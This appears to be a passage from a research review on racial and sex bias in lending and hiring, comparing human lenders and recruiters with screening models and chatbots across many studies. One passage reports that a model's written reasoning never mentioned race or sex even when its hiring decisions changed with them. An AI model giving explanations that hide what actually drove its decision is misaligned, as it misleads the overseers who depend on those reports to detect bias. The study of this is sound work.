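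When the researchers added an instruction to "use no bias", the approval gap vanished and the gap in rates fell by about 60 percent. Telling the model to obey two fair lending laws worked less well, removing about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the gap in rates. This partly supports Altman's remark that one can tell a model to ignore certain facts. But a bank that checked only approvals after adding the "use no bias" instruction would have missed that Black customers were still charged higher rates. The applications also stated race openly, and an instruction may do less to reduce bias triggered by names.

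Bowen and colleagues also made a small comparison with human lenders, matching 1,000 approved mortgages to repayment records. After adjusting for credit risk, they found no racial gap in the lenders' interest rates, or in GPT-4 Turbo's when it wasn't given borrowers' race. When it was given race, it set substantially higher rates for Black borrowers, who fell behind on payments no more often than white ones. With that information, the model was therefore more biased than the mortgage lenders, but it looked no worse than car lenders. An earlier study that Bowen and colleagues cite found that minority borrowers paid for car loans as if their credit scores were 37 points lower.

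All eight models date from early 2024 or before. Today's are far more capable, but that alone is no reason to assume the bias has gone. Anthropic's larger model had a much wider approval gap than its smaller one, although it also refused to answer roughly a quarter of the questions about Black applicants. In newer tests by Rozado (2026), for the Manhattan Institute, models chose between pairs of candidates for good outcomes such as promotions, university places and loans. Most chose women slightly more often than men, even when the profiles were swapped, whereas Bowen and colleagues had found no clear difference between the sexes. A bank therefore can't assume that a new model will have the same biases as the old one, or that they will favour the same groups.

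### The records that regulators hold

Lending suits automation better than most fields because lenders make the same narrow decision millions of times and later learn how most approved loans turned out. To learn about applicants it would normally refuse, a bank could also approve a random 1 percent of those just below its cutoff and see who repays. The bank would risk a few bad loans, whereas a court that tried the same thing might release someone dangerous.

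But how much automation can reduce bias depends on how biased the staff were to begin with. Mortgage lenders are closely supervised and their unexplained racial gap is already small, so software has little human bias left to remove. Bankers handling pandemic loans had almost no rules about whom to serve first, and automation made a large difference there. It probably helps most where lending is least supervised.

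US regulators could settle several of these disputes about mortgages with existing data. Their confidential files record each applicant's race, credit score, debts, deposit and outcome, along with the underwriting program's recommendation. Adding the applicant's savings, which the underwriting systems already receive, would show whether the last 2 points of the gap in refusals come from underwriters or from missing information. Regulators could also settle the dispute over price by comparing online and traditional lenders on interest and upfront fees together.

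Repayment records would help show how accurate underwriters' decisions are. Suppose underwriters approve 1,000 white and 200 Black applicants against the program's advice, all with the same predicted risk, and 60 of the white borrowers and 6 of the Black borrowers default. The default rates are 6 and 3 percent, which suggests that Black applicants had to be safer than white applicants to be approved. Refusals are harder to check, but some applicants turned down by one lender get a mortgage from another, and their payments would show how many of those refusals were mistakes.

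Small mortgage lenders don't have to report credit scores, so even these files are incomplete. Business lending is less well documented. The public loan records usually didn't include the owner's race, so Howell and colleagues had to infer it for most owners from a name and an address.

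## Hiring: recruiters against trained screening tools

Audit studies have measured recruiters' bias more directly than anyone has measured that of judges or loan officers. Researchers can invent job applicants and give them names that suggest their race, because employers usually answer them as they would real applicants, whereas economists who study lending often have to guess a borrower's race from a name. Far fewer researchers have compared a screening tool with the recruiters it would replace, and their results conflict on whether such tools help women and minorities.

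### How biased recruiters are

In their 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements with invented résumés, half under names such as Emily Walsh and half under names such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names, according to *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021).

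For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters did this on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company and sent each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair. Every job at a company was in a different county, so one manager was unlikely to handle several of them (*A Discrimination Report Card*, 2023). Bommasani and colleagues later compared these applications with pymetrics's records.

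Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which amounted to about 860 lost contacts over the experiment. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, though about one of the 23 is likely to be a false positive.

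Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. These biases cancelled out, like those of the ten loan officers at the hypothetical bank.

The baseline may not be purely human, since some of these employers could have used screening software. But the gaps varied little with which vendor supplied a company's hiring website, which suggests that algorithms didn't cause the differences between companies. The way a company organised its recruiting seems to have mattered more. Gaps were much smaller at companies whose calls to applicants came from a few central phone numbers.

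A more recently published audit supports the same conclusion. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from invented college graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Black men were 5.1 percentage points less likely than white men to get a callback for management jobs, but only 1.7 percentage points less likely for office and administrative jobs.

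The researchers also randomly added credentials, such as programming and data analysis skills, to some résumés. In jobs that employers can screen by fixed criteria, these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points, enough to close it. In jobs that call for more judgment, they raised everybody's chances without narrowing the gap. This suggests that recruiters discriminate less when they have less discretion, though it isn't proof, because the jobs also differ in other ways. If so, a screening tool might do better than recruiters who follow no set process simply because it applies fixed criteria, and a paper checklist could achieve some of the same improvement.

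### What a model can learn from inconsistent recruiters

Amazon's abandoned tool is the usual example of a model that learned bias from old hiring records. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) studied a model that also learned from such records but did better than the people who produced them.

A large company had trained the model to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In randomly selected cases, the model overrode the company's experienced résumé screeners. The interviewers didn't know who had chosen each candidate. Candidates whom the model picked and the screeners would have rejected were 14 percent more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both picked. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept the offer, and more productive once hired. The model increased hiring of women,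 racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

Cowgill's explanation is that the screeners were noisy as well as biased. An invented example shows how the noise helps. A recruiter fills each of 1,000 interview slots with either a graduate of a famous college, who has a 30 percent chance of passing, or a graduate of an obscure one, who has a 40 percent chance. The recruiter prefers famous colleges but is inconsistent, and gives 450 slots to the obscure college. The records then show 180 successful candidates from the obscure college and 165 from the famous one. A model trained on these records to select the more successful profile will choose the obscure college every time.

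A more consistent recruiter gives the obscure college only 200 interview slots. The records then contain 80 successes from the obscure college and 240 from the famous one, and the model chooses the famous college every time. The model is more biased than the recruiter, who still interviewed 200 people from the obscure college.

This example follows Cowgill's assumption that the company records who got an offer but not who got an interview, so rejected résumés look like failed interviews. If the company also recorded interviews, the model could compare pass rates of 40 and 30 percent and get the right answer from either recruiter's records. But if the recruiter had never interviewed anyone from the obscure college, recording interviews wouldn't help, because there would be no pass rate for that college.

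So the inconsistency that Kahneman and colleagues want to remove can also be useful. Once a model replaces the recruiters, unlikely candidates no longer get a chance by accident, and the next model can learn only from the candidates the previous one selected.

Cowgill also found that a model's weights are a poor guide to which applicants it helps. A model can mark down inexperienced applicants and still lead to more of them being hired, if the recruiters it replaces marked them down more heavily.

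### Giving unfamiliar candidates a chance

An employer could instead build the experimentation into the software. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company to simulate two ways of choosing whom to interview. An ordinary model selects the applicants most like those who succeeded before. The other model also gives applicants credit for uncertainty about how they would do, so it sometimes selects people the company knows little about.

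The second kind works roughly like this. Suppose a company has interviewed 1,000 people with a common background and hired 100, a rate of 10 percent, but has interviewed only 20 people with an unusual background and hired one, a rate of 5 percent. An ordinary model ranks the common background higher, so the company never learns whether the 5 percent was bad luck. The exploring model adds to each rate twice its standard error, a measure of how far off the rate may be by chance. The common background then scores 11.9 percent and the unusual one 14.7 percent, so the company interviews more people with the unusual background.

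If the company interviews another 80 of these candidates and hires 12, their hiring rate is now 13 percent and even an ordinary model would choose them. If it hires only four, their score falls to 9.4 percent and the model goes back to choosing candidates from the common background.

In the simulation, the exploring model selected a more diverse group of applicants than the company had, and those applicants were more likely to be hired. Li and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the ordinary model also raised the hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Because the two models had the same employer, applicants and measure of success, this comparison is the clearest evidence that a model's effect on minorities can depend on whether it explores.

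"Quality" here means only that the company hired the person. If its interviewers were biased, a model that predicts their decisions will favour the people they favoured. The results are also estimates, because nobody knows how the applicants who never got an interview would have done.

### Managers who overrule a test

When software only advises, a manager makes the final decision and may have information the software lacks. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work and found that the test improved hiring. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms adopted the test at different times across 131 locations.

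Managers could still choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who did this most made worse hires. They should have made better hires if they were spotting strengths that the test missed, so the result suggests that many were mistaken or biased. Any bias could as easily be a preference for confident talkers as prejudice against a protected group.

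Braun and colleagues cite an older study of a national retail chain by the economists Autor and Scarborough. A standardised test led the chain to hire people who stayed longer, and it didn't reduce the share of hires from minorities. The test improved hiring without making it noticeably more or less equal, which fits neither Lee's claim nor his critics' fears.

### Interviews led by AI

Until recently, these tools only scored people on paper or in tests. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that had started using a language model with a synthetic voice to interview people for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, the AI interviewer or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to make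 an offer.

Recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, but 9.73 percent of the applicants it interviewed got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by people. The applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report no drop in the productivity of the people hired. This suggests that recruiters weren't simply more generous about interviews they hadn't conducted themselves, since that should have led to worse hires. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains largely to consistency, because the AI covered the required topics more reliably than the recruiters did.

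The result most relevant to bias comes from a survey of applicants, in which 5.98 percent of those interviewed by people reported discrimination because of their sex, compared with 3.30 percent of those interviewed by the AI. That is plausible, since there is no reason to expect the AI to be colder to women. But the survey measured how applicants felt they were treated, and applicants can't see how others were scored. An interviewer can be friendly to a woman and still mark her down because of her sex. The experiment also can't show whether AI makes fairer hiring decisions, because people made all the decisions.

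*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, adds that the study covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the company's chief AI economist.

### The same interviews, scored twice

In a field experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (*A Brave New World of Hiring*, 2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored each interview by the same criteria. The table shows who would have made the shortlist.

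| | Men | Underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviewed | 59% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top 25% | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| AI tool's top 25% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| AI tool's top 10% | 42.2% | 42.0% |

The AI tool clearly favoured women and minorities more than the recruiters did. Whether it was less biased is another matter. The recruiters' shortlist looks much like the people they interviewed. By a rough calculation, a woman's chance of making it was about 85 percent of a man's, which satisfies the American four-fifths rule. A man's chance of making the AI tool's top quarter was only about 64 percent of a woman's, which doesn't. (Regulators would look at each job separately, and these figures combine three.)

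The tool's shortlist could still be the fairer one if the women were better candidates. To check the scores, the researchers looked up applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-point higher chance of having found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores added almost no predictive power once the AI score was known. Both were weak predictors, and even the AI score explained only about 2 percent of the variation.

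The AI scores predicted this about equally well for men and women, but that doesn't rule out bias. A tool could add half a point to every woman's score and still rank women correctly against each other. A better test would check calibration, meaning whether men and women with the same score did equally well afterwards. Even then, getting a new job is an imperfect measure of ability, because other employers' biases affect who gets hired. Some of those employers may also have used the same tool, in which case its scores would partly predict decisions it had influenced.

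Avery and colleagues found several weaknesses in the recruiters' scoring. Their scores drifted during the day, and the mark they gave the first answer strongly predicted their marks for the other four. But the comparison wasn't quite equal, because the tool read transcripts while the recruiters watched or listened to recordings and could react to a face, an accent or a voice. Giving recruiters only the transcripts might have reduced the difference without any AI.

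### Who stays in the running

An employer's choice of tool also affects who applies. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. It also reports that, in US surveys, the share of organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025.

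People don't always behave as such polls suggest. In the Philippine experiment, 78 percent of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. (Another 5 percent of those assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.)

Women may have particular reasons to prefer being assessed by AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Women were less likely than men to complete their applications, but the gap was smaller when applicants knew that AI would assess them. A survey suggested that women expected human evaluators to be biased. Evaluators did score women lower than men, but the difference in scores disappeared when the researchers showed them the AI's scores. In some cases,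 using AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants.

In the 2026 experiment, only 40 percent of applicants asked for a recorded interview, with no interviewer present, completed it. The rate was 68 percent for a live online interview and 85 percent for applicants who only had to confirm their interest. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. Whether AI or a person would assess the recording made little difference, so distrust of AI explains little of the dropout.

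In a follow-up survey, people rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and assumed the employer had invited more competitors. An employer that introduces recorded interviews but leaves the scoring to recruiters may therefore lose women at the interview stage without gaining any back during scoring.

Such losses also make it harder to evaluate the tools. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), an employer invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who did were probably keener on the job, so crediting the interview with all their later success would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared only people who had completed the interview, and randomly varied what recruiters saw about them.

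### Why the results differ

Not every trained tool helps women. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, and a model suggests candidates. When recruiters ignored the suggestions and searched on their own, women were 81 percent as likely as men to be contacted. If the portal had contacted the model's top suggestions, women would have been 70 percent as likely. The gap was smallest when recruiters looked at the suggestions before searching, with women 85 percent as likely as men to be contacted.

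The table compares this model with the others.

| Tool | What it learned to predict | Who made the comparison choices | Effect on women or minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé model for engineers | Passing an interview and getting an offer | The same company's screeners | More women and minorities hired |
| Ordinary model at a Fortune 500 company | Being hired after an interview | The same company | Far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants |
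| Exploring model at that company | Being hired after an interview | The same company | A more diverse selection |
| Commercial interview scorer | Experts' ratings of interviews | Outside recruiters scoring the same interviews | More women and minorities shortlisted |
| Danish CV model | Candidates' replies to recruiters | The same portal's recruiters, on other vacancies | Fewer women suggested |

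The label explains some of the disagreement. The interview scorer learned from more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so one rater's prejudice could partly cancel another's. The Danish model learned from how candidates responded when recruiters contacted them. Kaya and Bogers suspect that it picked up bias from a time when recruiters could still see names and photographs, which Jobindex hid in 2021. (Chatbots, which nobody trained to choose staff, show yet another pattern in résumé tests, favouring women but disadvantaging Black men, according to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*.)

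The model for engineers and the ordinary model at the Fortune 500 company had similar labels but opposite effects, so labels can't fully explain the difference. The people who screened engineers may have made decisions noisy enough to give the model examples of successful outsiders. That would fit Cowgill's theory, but nobody has measured the noise at both companies in the same way. Also, one result comes from an experiment with real hires and the other from a simulation.

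At Jobindex, recruiters chose when to skip the suggestions, and may have done so for particular kinds of vacancy. Kaya and Bogers also used the whole database as the baseline for comparing women's chances with men's. If most of the vacancies were for engineers and most women in the database were nurses, even a fair recruiter would contact fewer women. The finding that the model did worse than recruiters is more convincing than either figure alone, because it also holds for vacancies where recruiters did look at the suggestions. On those vacancies, the model's top candidates scored 71 percent and the recruiters' final choices scored 85 percent.

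Similar figures for recruiters and screening tools may mean different things when they come from different studies. In the audit of 108 companies, employers contacted Black applicants about 92 percent as often as white ones. The pymetrics models recommended Black applicants 90 percent as often. Because the audit used invented applicants who were equally qualified by design, the employers' gap is discrimination. The pymetrics applicants were not matched in this way, so part of that gap may reflect differences relevant to the job.

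### The people nobody hired

Nearly all of these studies have the selective-labels problem that also affects bail and lending, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Cowgill's experiment partly solved this by giving interviews to people the screeners had rejected, but the interviewers still decided whom to hire. LinkedIn profiles cover rejected applicants too, but they show only whether another employer hired them.

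An employer could get a much better answer by hiring some people at random. It would choose a job with countable output, such as handling customer calls, and draw 400 applicants by lottery from everyone who meets the basic requirements. Recruiters and the model would score all 400 without seeing each other's scores, and then each applicant would be offered a paid one-month trial. The employer would measure performance by output alone, without using supervisors' opinions.

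Suppose 200 men and 200 women take part, and 120 of each turn out to be good at the job. The recruiters would have hired 84 of the good men (70 percent) and 66 of the good women (55 percent). The model would have chosen 90 of the good men (75 percent) and 84 of the good women (70 percent). The gap between men and women is 15 points for the recruiters and 5 for the model, so good women would have a fairer chance with the model. The employer should also compare how many unsuitable people each would have hired, since a tool that accepts almost everybody will have a small gap.

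A cheaper version would hold the lottery only among applicants on whom the recruiters and the model disagree. That would show which of them makes better choices, but the employer would need to estimate how many good applicants each group contains to work out the gap. The full version costs more because the employer also pays some people whom both would have rejected, but it can't detect mistakes that the recruiters and the model share without including those people.

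## Language models as judges of people

Employers can also give a résumé to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which its developers didn't train on hiring records. Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people with ordinary prejudices. They then adjust the model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, a stage called *post-training*. If the chatbot treats men and women differently, the cause could be the text, the post-training or both.

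There is some evidence that post-training reduces bias. *Are AI models as divided as we are?* (Hu and Kyrychenko, 2024) reports tests of how more than 70 models write about "us" and "them". Most base models were about as biased as people towards writing kindly about "us" and harshly about "them", while chat models were far less biased. Further training on tweets by US Democrats and Republicans made the bias three to five times as large, and removing the most hostile tweets from the training data reduced it considerably. But the tests did not measure bias against protected groups or bias in decisions such as choosing an applicant.

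### Ranking résumés by similarity

Critics of AI hiring often quote a résumé experiment from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). The experiment tested embedding models rather than chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Software can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description, much as a search engine ranks documents.

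In a hypothetical example with lists of only two numbers, a job description becomes (0.60, 0.80), and a résumé with one name at the top becomes (0.80, 0.60). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.96. With a different name, the same résumé becomes (0.82, 0.57), and its similarity is 0.95. If the cutoff for the shortlist is 0.955, the second applicant misses it. Nobody asked the model whether to hire either applicant, but the name still affects the result because it is part of the text that is converted into numbers.

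Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and added names typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men to the résumés. They tested three embedding models on each occupation, for 27 tests in total, and checked whose résumés were among the 10 percent most similar to the job descriptions. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1 percent of tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. White men were favored over Black men in every test.

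The 85.1 percent is the share of tests, not of résumés, in which white names had an advantage that chance was unlikely to explain. Small and large advantages count the same, so the figure doesn't measure their size.

The result also depended on which white names the researchers chose. To match the US population, they picked white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names instead, the models favored Black names in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent. The models may have been responding largely to how familiar a name was. This would still disadvantage Black applicants, whose names are rarer in most English text, but it is a different fault from associating Black people with poor work.

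### Asking for a score or a choice

When researchers ask chatbots directly to assess people, the chatbots tend to show the opposite bias. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns suggesting a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers, and asked them to summarise the applicant's qualifications and then give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

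All else being equal, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated the three minority groups moderately higher than white applicants. Rewording the prompt made little difference for GPT-3.5, the only model the researchers tried this on. An instruction to follow US guidelines against discrimination also made little difference. In the version published in 2025, Gaebler and colleagues suggest that post-training meant to correct bias may have caused the gaps, though they didn't test this.

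In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. According to the researchers' summary for VoxDev, all five gave women higher scores than men, but most gave Black men lower scores than white men. In the 2024 version of the paper, which covers only GPT-3.5, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men with similar qualifications, white women scored 0.22 higher, and Black men scored 0.30 lower.

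Those differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they can affect who gets an interview because many applicants score close to any cutoff. If an employer interviewed everybody with a score of at least 80, about 35 percent would qualify. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 percentage points lower. An auditor who compared all Black applicants with all white ones would miss most of this, because the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.07 points.

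The form of the question can matter more than the choice of model. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on 700 job descriptions each, covering 70 professions. For each description, the model had to pick the better of two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, making 30,800 requests in total. An impartial model would choose women half of the time, since each CV appears once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The models chose women 56.9 percent of the time, and all 22 favored women. This means that in at least 13.8 percent of CV pairs, the model picked the woman both times, whichever CV she had.

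When Rozado asked the same models to rate each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between the sexes was negligible. A 10-point scale may be too coarse to show small preferences. Suppose a woman's name raises a model's estimate very slightly. Both candidates still get an 8, but a model that has to choose between two almost identical CVs will pick the woman nearly every time. Employers who use a chatbot to break ties between finalists would therefore get much more biased results than those who use it to score applications one at a time.

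Rozado also found that the models picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time, a stronger effect than that of sex. This is evidence against the idea that machines are free of noise. If a company listed its candidates alphabetically, Adams would have an advantage over Young.

### One old model, three results

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the broadest test so far and includes some fairly recent models. It copied the method that Kline and colleagues had used on large American employers. The study matched invented applicants to about 6,000 real job advertisements, told each model to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to offer a phone interview. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a Black or white name. Thirteen of them also judged 48,048 pairs of men and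 women.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.1 percentage points more often than for Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of 12 later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal from one generation of models to the next, and suspect that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the text and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names in 2024 and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap in 2026. The explanation doesn't fit models from other companies, such as GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in April 2026. It favoured Black names by 1.6 points, more than most of the older models did.

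The evidence for the starting point is also thin, because it comes from a single model that produced different results elsewhere:

| Test of GPT-3.5 | What the prompt asked for | Women compared with men | Black applicants compared with white ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | A hiring recommendation from 1 to 5 | Higher | Higher |
| An and colleagues | A score from 0 to 100 | Higher | Women higher, men lower |
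| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone interview | Lower | Lower |

The researchers may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, and the jobs and résumés differed. Even so, a model that favours women in two tests and men in a third doesn't have one fixed bias inherited from its training text. To measure the effect of post-training, a researcher would have to give the same résumés and prompt to one model before and after post-training. Comparing models by release date can't separate that effect from everything else that changed.

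Results for smaller models are also mixed. According to The Register (2025), six mid-sized open models chose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real Indian job advertisements. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025) reports that overall they were more likely to recommend men, especially for better-paid jobs. One of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, slightly favoured women in the test by Gao and colleagues.

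The newest models in these hiring tests are GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-5.1, which date from February to April 2026. None of the tests covers the much more capable models released since.

Some newer large models also tend to favour women when judging personal disputes. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged 1,298 conflicts. In conflicts between partners, the models put the full blame on a man about 23 percentage points more often than on a woman who had done the same thing. In public disputes the gap was about 6 points. Changing the sex of the person at fault in a couple also changed the sex of the partner, so part of the larger gap may come from favouring the female partner. A later experiment varied each person's sex separately in 11,270 disputes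 from Reddit. It found that models judged men more harshly and also favoured women on the other side of the dispute, and that the second effect was larger.

### Adding a description of the company

Telling the model not to discriminate worked in simple tests, including the one on mortgage approvals. But *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that it stopped working when the prompt was more like one an employer would write.

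Karvonen and Marks used real résumés from information technology, with names that signalled race and sex, and asked the models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. Without further context, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with identical résumés. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps between the sexes were usually smaller, and favoured women.

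Deleting the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds hardly changed the gaps, though those phrases had seemed a likely cause. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the commercial models. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

The models' explanations did not help detect the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. Lee expected AI to explain its decisions at least as well as people do, but these explanations were about as useful as a manager's sincere but mistaken denial that an applicant's sex affected the decision.

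Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a text, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers. The researchers gave it many short texts that differed only in the race of the person described, and averaged the lists separately for Black and white people. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *u*, that carries information about race. They then calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model reads a new résumé, the program replaces each list *v* with

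*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* · *u* measures how far the list lies along the race direction.

If texts about Black people average 3 on this measure and texts about white people average −1, the midpoint is 1. The program moves every résumé to 1 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. It does the same for sex, at each stage of the calculation. In the realistic tests, this reduced every gap to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below 1. It also lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

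An employer can do this only with an open model, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do it to their own products, but the experiment didn't include those. It also covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, so someone would have to find a separate direction for age or disability.

### Colleges, dialects and word associations

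All of these experiments indicate an applicant's group through a name or pronoun, which is what a developer would check. Karvonen and Marks also tried a subtler clue, removing the names and adding a line that said the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The internal correction also reduced this gap, although the researchers had built it without reference to colleges. This suggests the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

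When models judged people by dialect, the bias went against Black people. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models judged speakers of African American English and of standard American English. The prompts didn't mention race. A pair of sentences might be "he be working late" and "he usually works late". The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death in imaginary trials. When asked openly about African Americans, the same models described them much more positively. Post-training on human preferences widened the difference between the open and the hidden judgements.

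The newest model in that study was GPT-4, so the results describe older models, and the later hiring tests don't show whether the problem persists. Gaebler and colleagues included transcripts of what applicants said, but all eight versions of an application used the same words, so the comparison couldn't detect a penalty for dialect. This gap matters more now that companies use AI to conduct and score spoken interviews. A model could favour a Black name on a résumé and then mark down the same person's answers for dialect.

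Word-association tests are another way to look for hidden bias. A researcher might give a model the names Anna and Tom and ask it to match one of them to each word in a list, such as "physics", "poetry", "salary" and "wedding". The model may reject the statement that women are worse at physics and still give physics to Tom every time. The psychologist Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported this kind of result in a 2025 paper, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Karvonen and Marks cite it among studies that also found such biases in simulated decisions.

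An association alone harms nobody, and some associations are accurate, since most physicists are men. An association becomes unfair when it affects a particular woman's application for a physics job. The résumé experiments test for that effect directly, and in most of them women did better than men. So a stereotype in a word test is poor evidence of whether a model will favor men or women in hiring.

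### People on the same task

Very few of these experiments also gave their cases to people. The nearest thing to a human baseline for hiring is the audit of large employers by Kline and colleagues. White applicants had a 2.1-percentage-point advantage over Black applicants with both GPT-3.5-turbo and those employers, but the model approved 91 percent of all applicants, while the employers contacted 24 percent. Black applicants' chances of a positive response were therefore about 98 percent of white applicants' with the model and 92 percent with the employers.

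Some of the later models compare less well with the employers. Llama-3.1-8B approved 42 percent of applicants and favoured Black names by 3 percentage points, so white applicants' chances were about 93 percent of Black applicants'. This bias is nearly as large as the employers', but in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two groups practically equal chances, so it was less biased than the employers on this task. However, it read a tidy profile with no company description, and Karvonen and Marks have shown that such a description can change a model's decisions substantially.

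Hu and Kyrychenko compared chatbots with the people using them in real conversations. The chatbots showed substantial bias towards "us" and against "them", but the users showed more. However, users choose the subject, and someone who opens a conversation to complain about a rival group will naturally write more hostile sentences than a system trained to reply politely. To compare them fairly, a researcher would have to ask both to write about the same groups.

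*Uprzedzony jak… AI?* (Mielnik, 2026), an article in the Polish magazine CHIP, describes a 2026 experiment in which Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji at Harvard gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same task that people had done in a 2019 study. In one scenario, a man and a woman work in a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and the question is which of them performed an operation.

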